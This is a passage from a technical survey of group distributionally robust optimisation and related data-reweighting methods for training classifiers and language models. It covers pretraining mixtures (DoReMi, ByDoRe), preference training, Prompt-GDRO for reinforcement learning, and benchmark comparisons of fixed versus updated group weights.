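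Group DRO lowered the score by 1.91 points on average for the three smaller models. STaR-DRO raised it for the three larger models and left the smallest almost unchanged, although Fodeh and colleagues describe an improvement at all four sizes. STaR-DRO's sub-code scores did rise at every size, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The tables don't include the spread between random seeds, so each one-point gain is weak evidence on its own.

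They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Change in code F1 from ordinary fine-tuning | Average validation loss over the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0.328 |
| Group DRO | −2.11 | 0.301 |
| STaR-DRO | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| STaR-DRO without bounded multipliers | −0.55 | 0.310 |
| STaR-DRO without the moving average | +0.07 | 0.310 |
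| STaR-DRO without dividing by the batch average | +0.27 | 0.319 |

Each component seems to matter, and the bounded multipliers affect F1 most. The comparison does not test the Tsallis update by itself. In the study's tests of the weights, every group kept substantial weight under the default settings, so exact zeros probably do not explain the gains.

STaR-DRO's advantage over group DRO came mostly from common groups, where its average validation loss was 0.309 against 0.332 for group DRO. On rare groups, both methods averaged 0.286. This may partly reflect a bias in the second step towards groups that appear often, because $a_g$ is zero for absent groups and averages 1 for the groups present. A group of average difficulty that is in every batch gains five times as much per step as a group that is twice as hard but appears in one batch out of ten. The two most common codes ended up with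 about a quarter of the weight each.

This bias may have been harmless on this dataset, since the frequent groups also had the higher loss under ordinary fine-tuning (0.358, against 0.313 for the rare groups). On datasets where the rare groups are harder, the rule could disadvantage them. Balanced batches would remove the bias.

The study's tests of the weights also illustrate healthy and unhealthy logs. With the default settings, the effective number of groups was about 6.4 out of nine. Aggressive settings put more than 94% of the weight on two groups, for an effective number below three. Weak settings, or a late start, left every weight between 0.093 and 0.113, close to the equal share of 0.111. Fodeh and colleagues suggest starting with small steps, because it is easier to strengthen weak reweighting than to repair a run whose weights have concentrated on a few groups. They also suggest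 making $(\alpha-1)\eta$ inversely proportional to the number of groups.

Two simpler choices helped keep the method stable. Reweighting began only in the second of three epochs, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hard. Raising the penalty on large parameters from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest from 0.12 to 0.08.

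### Weights from gradients instead of losses

Another approach stores no group weights at all. Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, compute the gradient $g_i$ of each group in a batch and choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Let $\bar g$ be the shortest convex combination of the group gradients $g_i$ on a batch. Moving from $\bar g$ toward any $g_i$ cannot shorten it, so $g_i \cdot \bar g \ge \|\bar g\|^2$. A small enough step along $-\bar g$ therefore does not increase any group's loss on that batch.

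Suppose the gradients of two groups are $(4, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their plain average is $(1.5, 1)$, and a step against it raises the second group's loss, because the dot product of $(1.5, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ is $-0.5$. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. It equals $(0, 1)$, and a step against it lowers both losses equally. This method recomputes the weights from scratch at every step, so they cannot accumulate noise or get stuck, and there is no weight step size to tune.

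Bui and colleagues designed GRAIN to reduce differences between random seeds, and by default its groups are arbitrary parts of a batch. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on medical questions with ten seeds, GRAIN raised average accuracy from 46.1% to 67.6% and cut the standard deviation from 19 points to 0.6. An older method that adjusts conflicting gradients reached 69.9% on the same task.

Their measure of conflict is also useful for diagnosis. They split each batch into two random halves and counted the steps at which the two halves' gradients pointed in opposing directions and were unusually short. In one pair of runs that differed only in the seed, this happened at 43% of steps in the run that ended at 53% accuracy and at 12% of steps in the run that reached 84%. Comparing the gradients of labelled groups in the same way would show whether helping one group currently harms another.

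GRAIN is not a substitute for group DRO, because its weights depend on the gradients, not on which group has the highest loss. The group with the shortest gradient often gets the most weight, as in the example. If the network already fits one labelled group almost perfectly, that group's gradient is close to zero, so the shortest combination of the gradients is too, and training nearly stops for every group.

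## Reweighting groups when training language models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) in a huge collection, and later stages tune it with people's preferences or with rewards for correct answers. Researchers have applied group DRO's weight update at each stage, with groups defined by source of text, goal or level of difficulty. In much of this work, the group weights determine which data the model should learn from most, and researchers judge the result by average benchmark scores, not by the worst-group error that the update was designed to reduce.

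### Choosing pretraining data with DoReMi

A pretraining collection mixes sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers have to choose the proportions. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make this choice. Their main dataset was The Pile, an 800 GB collection with 22 sources, or domains, and each domain was one group. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the dataset's default proportions.
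2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. Every batch samples the domains with equal probability, and the group score is the proxy's excess loss over the reference model.
3. Average the group weights over all the proxy's training steps.
4. Discard the proxy and train a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch, on text sampled in the averaged proportions.

The score compares the two small models token by token and replaces negative differences with zero. If a batch has $N_g$ tokens from domain $g$, the score is

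$$\lambda_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{j=1}^{N_g} \max\{\ell_{\theta,j} - \ell_{\text{ref},j},\; 0\},$$

where $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the losses of the proxy and the reference model on token $j$. The update multiplies each weight by $\exp(\lambda_g)$, rescales the weights, and mixes in 0.1% of equal weights. This is a weight step size of 1, which is large. A domain whose score stays 0.1 above another's gains on it by a factor of 2.7 every ten steps.

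Replacing negative values with zero means a domain can gain weight because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if the proxy is no worse overall. Suppose the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on half of a domain's tokens and 1 lower on the other half. The average excess loss is zero, but the score is 0.5. Xie and colleagues clip because they take the update to require non-negative losses, but it would also work with negative scores when every domain appears in the batch, since only the differences between scores matter then.

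With convex losses, the averaged group weights from step 3 approach the fixed mixture of groups on which ordinary training would find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. For neural networks, the evidence for averaging the group weights comes from experiments.

After 200,000 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model was 6.5 points more accurate than a model trained on The Pile's default proportions, on average over five question-answering and text-completion tasks. It reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, about 2.6 times sooner. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The learned proportions differ greatly from the defaults:

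| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The amount of ArXiv text in the training run fell from about 11 billion tokens to 0.4 billion, yet the large model's loss on ArXiv text still improved, as it did on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the text in between carries over to the rest. They did not test this explanation on the large model.

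They also varied the size of the proxy. In the next table, log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so the middle column is a worst-group loss.

| Proxy model | Log-perplexity on the worst domain | Average over the 22 domains |
|---|---|---|
| None (default proportions) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

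Every proxy improved the large model, both on the worst domain and on average. But the 6.5-point gain in accuracy comes from the best of the four proxy sizes. With the proxies of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the large model reached the baseline's accuracy a little less than twice as fast. The largest proxy raised the share of OpenWebText most, rather than Pile-CC, so the method can produce quite different mixtures from the same data.

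### Why the proxy itself performs badly

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on every domain, even though it was trained with group DRO, which aims to improve the worst domain. Its worst-domain log-perplexity was 2.11, against 1.94 for the ordinary model. A third model of that size, trained by ordinary methods on data sampled in the learned proportions, reached 1.92.

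Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from weighting the loss instead of resampling the data. The proxy's batches contain 512 examples spread evenly over the domains, about 23 from each. If the weights are those in the table above, Pile-CC has 61% of the weight but under 5% of the examples. The effective sample size is then about 60 examples per batch, so the proxy trains on much noisier gradients than a model whose batches follow the learned proportions. An and colleagues' analysis of resampling and loss weighting also supports this explanation.

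The result also depends on the reference model, because if that model is weak on a rare domain, the excess loss there looks small. On the GLaM dataset, which has eight domains, Xie and colleagues started from equal proportions, and the first round gave a model about as accurate as the baseline. They then trained a new reference model on the learned proportions and repeated the search. The share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%, and the share of forums fell from 16% to 4%. The new shares are close to the 27% and 2% that earlier developers chose by tuning on benchmark tasks, and the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained on the tuned proportions. A third round changed almost nothing.

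*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) treats the reference as an open choice for the same reason. Its comparison includes three versions of DoReMi, with reference models trained on equal proportions, proportions that match the amount of data available, and the mixture used for OLMo 1.7.

### Later tests of the learned proportions

DoReMi's weights can take a long time to settle. In *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a rival way to choose mixtures, DoReMi gave ArXiv 25.1% of the data after 1,000 proxy steps, 17.2% after 2,000, 9.5% after 5,000 and 5.7% after 10,000. If these are running averages from a single run, ArXiv's average weight over the last 5,000 steps was only about 2%, and the much higher early weights still raise the final figure. A team that stopped training the proxy early would therefore train its large model on a very different mixture.

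In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) plotted DoReMi's weights during training and found that they oscillate strongly. Pretraining usually passes over each text once, so every update relies on a new, noisy estimate of each domain's loss. Yuan and colleagues argue that DoReMi may need most of the corpus before its averaged weights stabilise.

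Their alternative, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures. At each step, a small network takes the current loss on every domain and outputs the distribution's parameters. The method draws a mixture from this distribution, trains the proxy on a batch with those proportions, and adjusts the small network to lower the proxy's loss on validation data. A penalty keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow.

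To compare methods, Yuan and colleagues used a proxy model with 1 million parameters to search for a mixture of 17 Pile domains. They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens in the chosen proportions, and averaged its scores on 13 benchmarks. RegMix, the strongest of the existing methods they tested, fits a function that predicts validation loss from the mixture.

| Proportions | Average benchmark score | Computation for the search (operations) |
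|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 45.75% | none |
| Pile-CC alone | 47.83% | none |
| DoReMi | 47.94% | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
| RegMix | 48.22% | $3.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% | $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ |

DoReMi beat the human-chosen domain weights by about 2 points, but training on web pages alone did almost as well, so most of its gain may come from using more general web text, which requires no search for weights. The benchmarks also don't measure performance on the worst domain. Both RegMix and ByDoRe aim for a low loss on held-out Pile-CC text, and the study does not compare the final models by their loss on each domain.

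The argument about computation is also weaker than it looks. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in total for the 1-billion-parameter model. DoReMi's search therefore added only about 0.2% to the total, even though it took 87 times as much computation as ByDoRe's. The search's computation matters much more with a proxy as large as the original one.

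ByDoRe's tests give some support for using resampling in group DRO. Sampling the domains within each batch in the learned proportions lowered validation loss faster than drawing them equally and weighting their losses.

In a harder test with only two domains, GitHub code and Enron emails, RegMix fell to 33.2%, well below the human-chosen mixture at 37.7%. DoReMi reached 38.2% and ByDoRe 38.4%. RegMix assumes that mixtures will rank the same on large amounts of data as on small amounts. DoReMi does not need this assumption, which does not hold for these two domains.

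DoReMi is still a standard point of comparison in 2026. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for selecting and mixing training data, uses the same procedure with reference and proxy models of 0.5 billion parameters and a final model of 1.5 billion. But the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes proportional sampling as common in large-scale training. This method does not search for domain weights and instead samples each domain in proportion to its number of tokens.

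### Changing the mixture during the main run

DoReMi fixes the proportions before the large model starts training. Another option is to adjust them as that model learns, which avoids the need for a proxy model.

*Sheared LLaMA* (2023) reweighted data domains while training smaller models, which were made by removing parts of LLaMA 2 and then continuing pretraining. Removing parts may harm performance on some domains more than on others. The method, dynamic batch loading, sets a reference loss for each domain by estimating what a LLaMA 2 model of the smaller size would have achieved. It periodically compares the model's current loss with this reference and uses an exponential update to raise the share of training data from domains where the loss is above the reference.

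When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained with the original proportions, its loss on GitHub code fell below the reference loss for that domain, while its loss on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed above its reference. Dynamic batch loading made these gaps nearly equal. Evening out the gaps is closer to the worst-group objective than raising the benchmark average. However, the reference losses are estimates, and a poor estimate for one domain would shift training data toward the wrong domains.

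Online data mixing also works without a proxy. It uses the bandit algorithm Exp3 with a moving average of each domain's loss. The DataFlex version keeps the default proportions for the first 2,000 steps and then changes them periodically. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* points out a flaw in the originally published formula. The exploration rate multiplies the scores inside a softmax and shrinks toward zero, so all domains end up with equal weights regardless of their losses.

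If developers know the task they care about, they have no reason to guard against the worst domain. Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024), in *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, keep the multiplicative update but replace the loss with a measure of usefulness. They compute the gradient $\nabla L_g$ of the loss on domain $g$ and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{task}}$ of the loss on a few examples of the target task, and update

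$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\alpha_g \exp(\eta\, \nabla L_g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}})}{\sum_j \alpha_j \exp(\eta\, \nabla L_j \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}})},$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the domain's share of the data. A large dot product means that a small step on domain $g$ would also lower the loss on the task. The paper's listing of the algorithm has a minus sign in the exponent, which would take data away from the most useful domains, but the derivation requires the plus sign.

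Each update of the domain shares needs one gradient per domain and one for the task. With 22 domains and an update every 100 steps, this adds about 23% to the computation. A moving average of the shares keeps the mixture from changing too quickly. The method can protect against overfitting to a small domain, because the gradients of memorised text stop helping the task. However, a domain that does not help the task can nearly disappear from the training mixture.

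### Worst-group preference training

After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model of what people like. The loss on a pair is

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

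where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Averaging this loss over all pairs favours the preferences of whichever people supplied most of them.

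*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss. The groups can be sets of people with different preferences. The method alternates gradient steps on the model with multiplicative updates of the group weights. It also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, which reduces the conflict between them. The paper reports better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences between group losses than with ordinary DPO.

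Before DPO begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every preference pair has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and all groups have the same average loss. The weights can respond only once the groups' losses start to fall at different rates. Groups with more internal disagreement also get more weight, as groups with noisy labels do, unless the score is the excess loss.

*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a question-answering dataset on EU financial rules, describes the worst-group version of DPO alongside other robust versions. *TPO* (2026) extends group DRO with a hierarchical objective for cases where preferences in use differ from those in training.

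### Group DRO with four goals as groups

Groups can also stand for goals instead of people. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses rated for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For each goal, they built a separate set of preference pairs from responses with different ratings. They applied several methods to two small models, Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion).

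Group DRO used a weight step size of 0.1, at which a lasting loss difference of 0.01 between two goals changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 steps. The method that gives the paper its name combines the gradients instead. It chooses non-negative coefficients $c_i$ that sum to one and make

$$\Big\| \sum_i c_i \frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i} \Big\|$$

as small as possible, and then applies these coefficients to the original gradients. Like GRAIN, it looks for the shortest combination, but it first divides each gradient by its loss, so that a goal the model already satisfies does not take nearly all the weight. For the DPO loss, the gradient and the loss shrink together as the model fits a pair, so their ratio does not vanish and training does not stall.

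The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each model's responses with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The table gives net win rates (the share of wins minus the share of losses) in percentage points. The worst goal is the one with the lowest net win rate.

| Method | Gemma 2, overall | Gemma 2, worst goal | Qwen2.5, overall | Qwen2.5, worst goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 4.7 | −64.1 | −61.4 |
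| DPO on summed ratings | 14.6 | 4.7 | −62.3 | −58.8 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | 5.2 | −60.1 | −57.4 |
| Group DRO | 15.3 | 5.3 | −60.9 | −57.7 |
| MGDA-DECOUPLED | 16.0 | 5.6 | −59.4 | −57.1 |

Group DRO is meant to improve the worst goal, but its rate there was 0.1 points higher than that of equal weights on Gemma 2 and 0.3 points lower on Qwen2.5. Both differences are far too small to matter, since each rate has a standard error of more than half a point on about 15,000 test prompts. MGDA-DECOUPLED beat equal weights on every goal for both models, but also by small margins.

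UltraFeedback is a weak test of any method for balancing goals. The four sets of pairs come from the same prompts and responses, and goals such as honesty and truthfulness overlap heavily, so the model rarely has to trade one for another. Groups of people who want opposite things would be a harder test, and group DRO might help more there.

### Difficulty bins in reinforcement learning

Developers train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which shares its abbreviation with worst-group preference optimisation. In group relative policy optimisation, a group is a set of answers sampled for one problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes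 answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

Panaganti and colleagues add group weights to this in a method they call Prompt-GDRO. The groups are ten difficulty bins, and a problem's bin depends on its recent pass@8, the share of attempts in which at least one of eight answers is correct. Problems change bins as the model improves. To prevent a problem from switching back and forth by chance, the method moves it only when its pass@8 crosses a boundary by a set margin. Each training step then does the following:

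1. Average the GRPO loss over the problems from each bin in the batch.
2. Optionally, divide this average by the bin's share of the batch. The settings for the experiments include this division.
3. Update a moving average $S_b$ for each bin, which gives the newest value a weight of 0.12.
4. Clip $S_b$ to a fixed range and compute $\omega_b = \exp(0.65\, S_b)$.
5. Multiply the standardised rewards of every problem in bin $b$ by $\omega_b$, or by 15 if $\omega_b$ is larger.

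The method also defines bin probabilities by mixing the rescaled weights with 1% of equal weights. But step 5 uses the weights before rescaling and mixing, so the mixing doesn't affect the model's update.

Dividing a bin's average loss by its share of the batch corrects for frequency twice, because averaging already does so once. Suppose two bins both have an average loss of 0.05, but one holds 40% of the batch and the other 2%. Their scores are then 0.125 and 2.5. If the clipping range allows a score of 2.5, the multipliers are 1.1 and 5.1, so each problem in the rare bin counts almost five times as much as one in the common bin, although it is no harder. The common bin still has about four times as much total influence, because the method doesn't change each bin's share of the batch.

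The loss is also a poor measure of difficulty. Within each problem, the standardised rewards average zero, so before the model changes, the main part of the loss is zero for every problem, easy or hard. The rest is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001. The bins' weights differed clearly in the experiments, so most of the difference must have come from either later changes during the update or the division by share.

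Extra weight cannot help on problems the model never solves. If all four sampled answers are wrong, every standardised reward is zero, and multiplying it by 15 changes nothing. A problem the model solves 1% of the time gives a mixture of right and wrong answers in only about 4% of batches, compared with 88% for one it solves half the time. The model therefore learns most from problems of medium difficulty.

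Panaganti and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Early in training, the weighted average bin was higher than the average bin in the data, so the weights favoured problems the model solved more often than usual. The paper describes this as a focus on the frontier of what the model can learn. Dividing by share may also contribute, since bins with high pass@8 are rare while the model is weak. Either way, their method differs from a worst-group method, which would put its weight on the bin with the lowest accuracy.

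### Results on Qwen3 and MATH

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 14,000 maths problems and tested them on six sets of benchmarks in maths and science. The table compares ordinary GRPO with Prompt-GDRO. Its last column shows the accuracy of single answers, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | pass@8 | Relative gain in pass@8 | Average single-answer accuracy |
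|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% → 55.7% | 9.7% | 25.8% → 29.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56.3% → 63.7% | 13.1% | 38.0% → 43.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 62.0% → 67.6% | 9.0% | 43.6% → 46.9% |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points of pass@8 at all three sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are somewhat too high for both methods. They are also averages over benchmarks, which cannot show whether the hardest problems gained most. The hardest benchmark is AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Two years of AIME, with 30 problems a year and eight answers per problem, give 480 answers per model, and Prompt-GDRO got seven or eight more of them right at each size.

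A second method from the same work, Rollout-GDRO, reached similar results without changing the weights on problems. It samples an average of four answers per problem, but varies the number between 2 and 12 depending on the bin. When gradient noise differs between bins, the best number of answers per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's gradient variance. For two equally common bins, one with four times the variance of the other, that means about 5.3 and 2.7 answers. Rollout-GDRO raised pass@8 by 9.2% to 10.6% in relative terms. These similar results suggest that much of the benefit may come from reducing gradient noise with the same computation, and less from protecting the worst group.

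Only a smaller study, on the MATH benchmark, measures worst-group accuracy directly:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with one answer | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | not applicable |
| Group DRO on fixed classes of problem | 37.7% | about 12 |
| Prompt-GDRO's moving-average weights | 39.6% | about 24 |

Both robust methods improved on ordinary GRPO. With fixed classes, the weights concentrated on about half as many groups as with the moving average. Panaganti and colleagues call this a toy study. The 1.9-point difference between the two robust methods is weak evidence that one is better, because an accuracy near 38% measured on a group of 100 test problems has a standard error of about 5 points.

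## Choosing between fixed and updated weights, and checking the result

Updating the group weights during training is worth considering only when the aim is a low worst-group error, since fixed importance weights already suit a known deployment mixture. Updating adds a step size to tune, a sampling correction to get right and several new ways to fail, so it is justified only if it achieves something that weights fixed in advance cannot.

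### When some fixed weighting is enough

The result of Sagawa and colleagues that some fixed weights suit the best worst-group model holds if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex and compact (closed and bounded). The argument is short. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-group loss that any model can reach. For convex losses, the minimum and the maximum can trade places:

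$$V = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_q \min_\theta \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Let $q^*$ be the weights that attain the maximum on the right. Under $q^*$, every model has a weighted loss of at least $V$. The best worst-group model, $\theta^*$, has no group loss above $V$, so its weighted loss is also at most $V$. Its weighted loss therefore equals $V$, and $\theta^*$ minimises the loss weighted by $q^*$. Only groups that tie for the highest loss at $\theta^*$ have positive weight in $q^*$, because otherwise the weighted average would be lower than $V$.

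The weighted loss can have other minimisers. With two groups whose losses are $(1+\theta)/2$ and $(1-\theta)/2$, the equally weighted loss is 0.5 for every $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. Training could stop at $\theta = 1$, where one group has a loss of 1, even though both groups have a loss of 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. This can't happen if the weighted loss is strictly convex, because it then has only one minimiser.

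Group sizes do not determine $q^*$. If the second group's squared error is multiplied by four in the toy problem with groups at $-1$ and $+1$, the worst-group loss is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$, where both groups have a loss of 1.78. The weighted gradients cancel there only if the first group has a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3. Equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.6$ and a worst-group loss of 2.56.

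This calculation gave $\theta^*$ first and the weights afterwards. Finding the weights first means solving the problem on the right of the equation above, where testing each candidate $q$ requires training a whole model. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 286 candidates for four groups and 3,003 for six. Group DRO searches for the weights and the model in a single run.

### When every fixed weighting fails

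Without convexity, fixed weights can fail, as in Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample with two data points, where the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. The simplest numbers that produce this result are:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Weighted loss, 50/50 | Weighted loss, 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours point 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
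| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Favours point 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Whatever the weights, the model that favours the heavier point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, which is lower than the compromise's. On a graph of one loss against the other, with each model as a dot, the compromise lies above the straight line between the two extreme models. Fixed weights can only select models on the lower convex boundary of the dots, so they never select the compromise.

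The counterexample does not prove that group DRO would find the compromise, because group DRO's convergence guarantee also assumes convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues add that, under some technical conditions, there are fixed weights for which $\theta^*$ is a stationary point, where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. With those weights, gradient descent would stop if it reached $\theta^*$, even though the weighted loss is lower elsewhere. For neural networks, the choice between fixed and updated weights therefore depends on experiments.

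### What the benchmark comparisons found

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, resampling with equal group shares, and group DRO. They tried the same L2 penalties for each method and stopped at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The ± values are standard errors based on the size of the test group.

| Benchmark | Measure | ERM | Equal-share resampling | Group DRO |
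|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 |
| | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 |
| | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 |
| | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, fixed weights achieve more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO still leads by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, each two standard errors or less. On MultiNLI, it leads resampling by 12.9 points, or about six standard errors.

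Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues ran each of their 50 combinations of settings per method five times. They tested both resampling and discarding data until the groups or classes had equal sizes. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
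| Class-balanced resampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group-balanced resampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding to equal groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Discarding averaged 1.7 points below group DRO, and the whole gap comes from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, discarding averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too crude for MultiNLI, where only 7% of training pairs contain the negation words. Equal group shares give those pairs half of the weight, and discarding keeps only 4% of the data, whereas group DRO can use a mixture closer to the original data.

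Idrissi and colleagues also report that discarding is seven times faster than group DRO, but that figure is the time per epoch, and discarding shortens each epoch by leaving fewer images. On Waterbirds, the best discarding run needed about 39,000 images in total (about 175 epochs of 224), while the best group DRO run needed 29,000 (six epochs of 4,795). On CelebA, discarding needed far fewer images, about 45,000 against 2.5 million.

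Group DRO may have been at a slight disadvantage in this comparison, because its weight step size stayed at 0.1 throughout.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work mostly confirms that simple balancing is hard to beat. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested text classifiers on data from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and this was reversed in the test data. They ran each method with 16 random combinations of settings and five seeds. Across three datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 65% for discarding, 64% for resampling, and 57% for both ERM and group DRO.

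Group DRO's result here may be due to the groups it was given. The toolkit balances each batch by source and describes its robust methods as working on data split by source. If its group DRO defined groups by source but not label, it repeated the mistake in the dialect partition, and the experiment is weak evidence about how group DRO performs with proper groups.

Equal shares are not the only good fixed choice. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, modelled the genuine and misleading features as Gaussian variables and calculated the accuracy for about 118,000 training mixtures of four groups. With moderately informative features, equal shares averaged 92.1% accuracy across the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. They then trained networks on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets, and many unbalanced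 mixtures matched or beat the balanced one. Some must have done so by luck, since the best of 343 noisy results will usually beat any single one.

Pan and colleagues also derive a direction in which to change the mixture. In one test on synthetic Waterbirds images, resampling toward the resulting mixture gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, against 36.6% for equal shares. For discarding examples until the groups have equal shares, the same comparison reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over the groups of 77.7%. At least one of those two figures is wrong, because the average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

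If many mixtures are almost equally good, trying a few may be enough, which weakens the argument that the right fixed weights are too hard to find.

A method's rank on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its rank on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, while those on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. Developers therefore need to compare methods on their own data.

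### Validation data, tuning and seeds

Group labels matter most when choosing the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings and epochs by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, every method got worse. The loss was 10.4 points for discarding data to equalise groups, 14.9 for group DRO and 24.4 for discarding data to equalise classes. Using group labels in training helped much less, with group DRO beating class-balanced resampling by 4.3 points. A team that can label only a few thousand examples should therefore label validation data first. Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to select a model, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* selects every model it compares by worst-group accuracy.

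The labelled set also has to contain enough rare examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods on image datasets whose validation data was as skewed as the training data, as it often is in medicine. They found that the shortage of rare examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds edited copies of training images, so it does not depend only on reweighting the few rare ones.

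A validation set of 1,000 images with the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training data would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, so it is better to collect extra examples of the rare groups for validation, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds.

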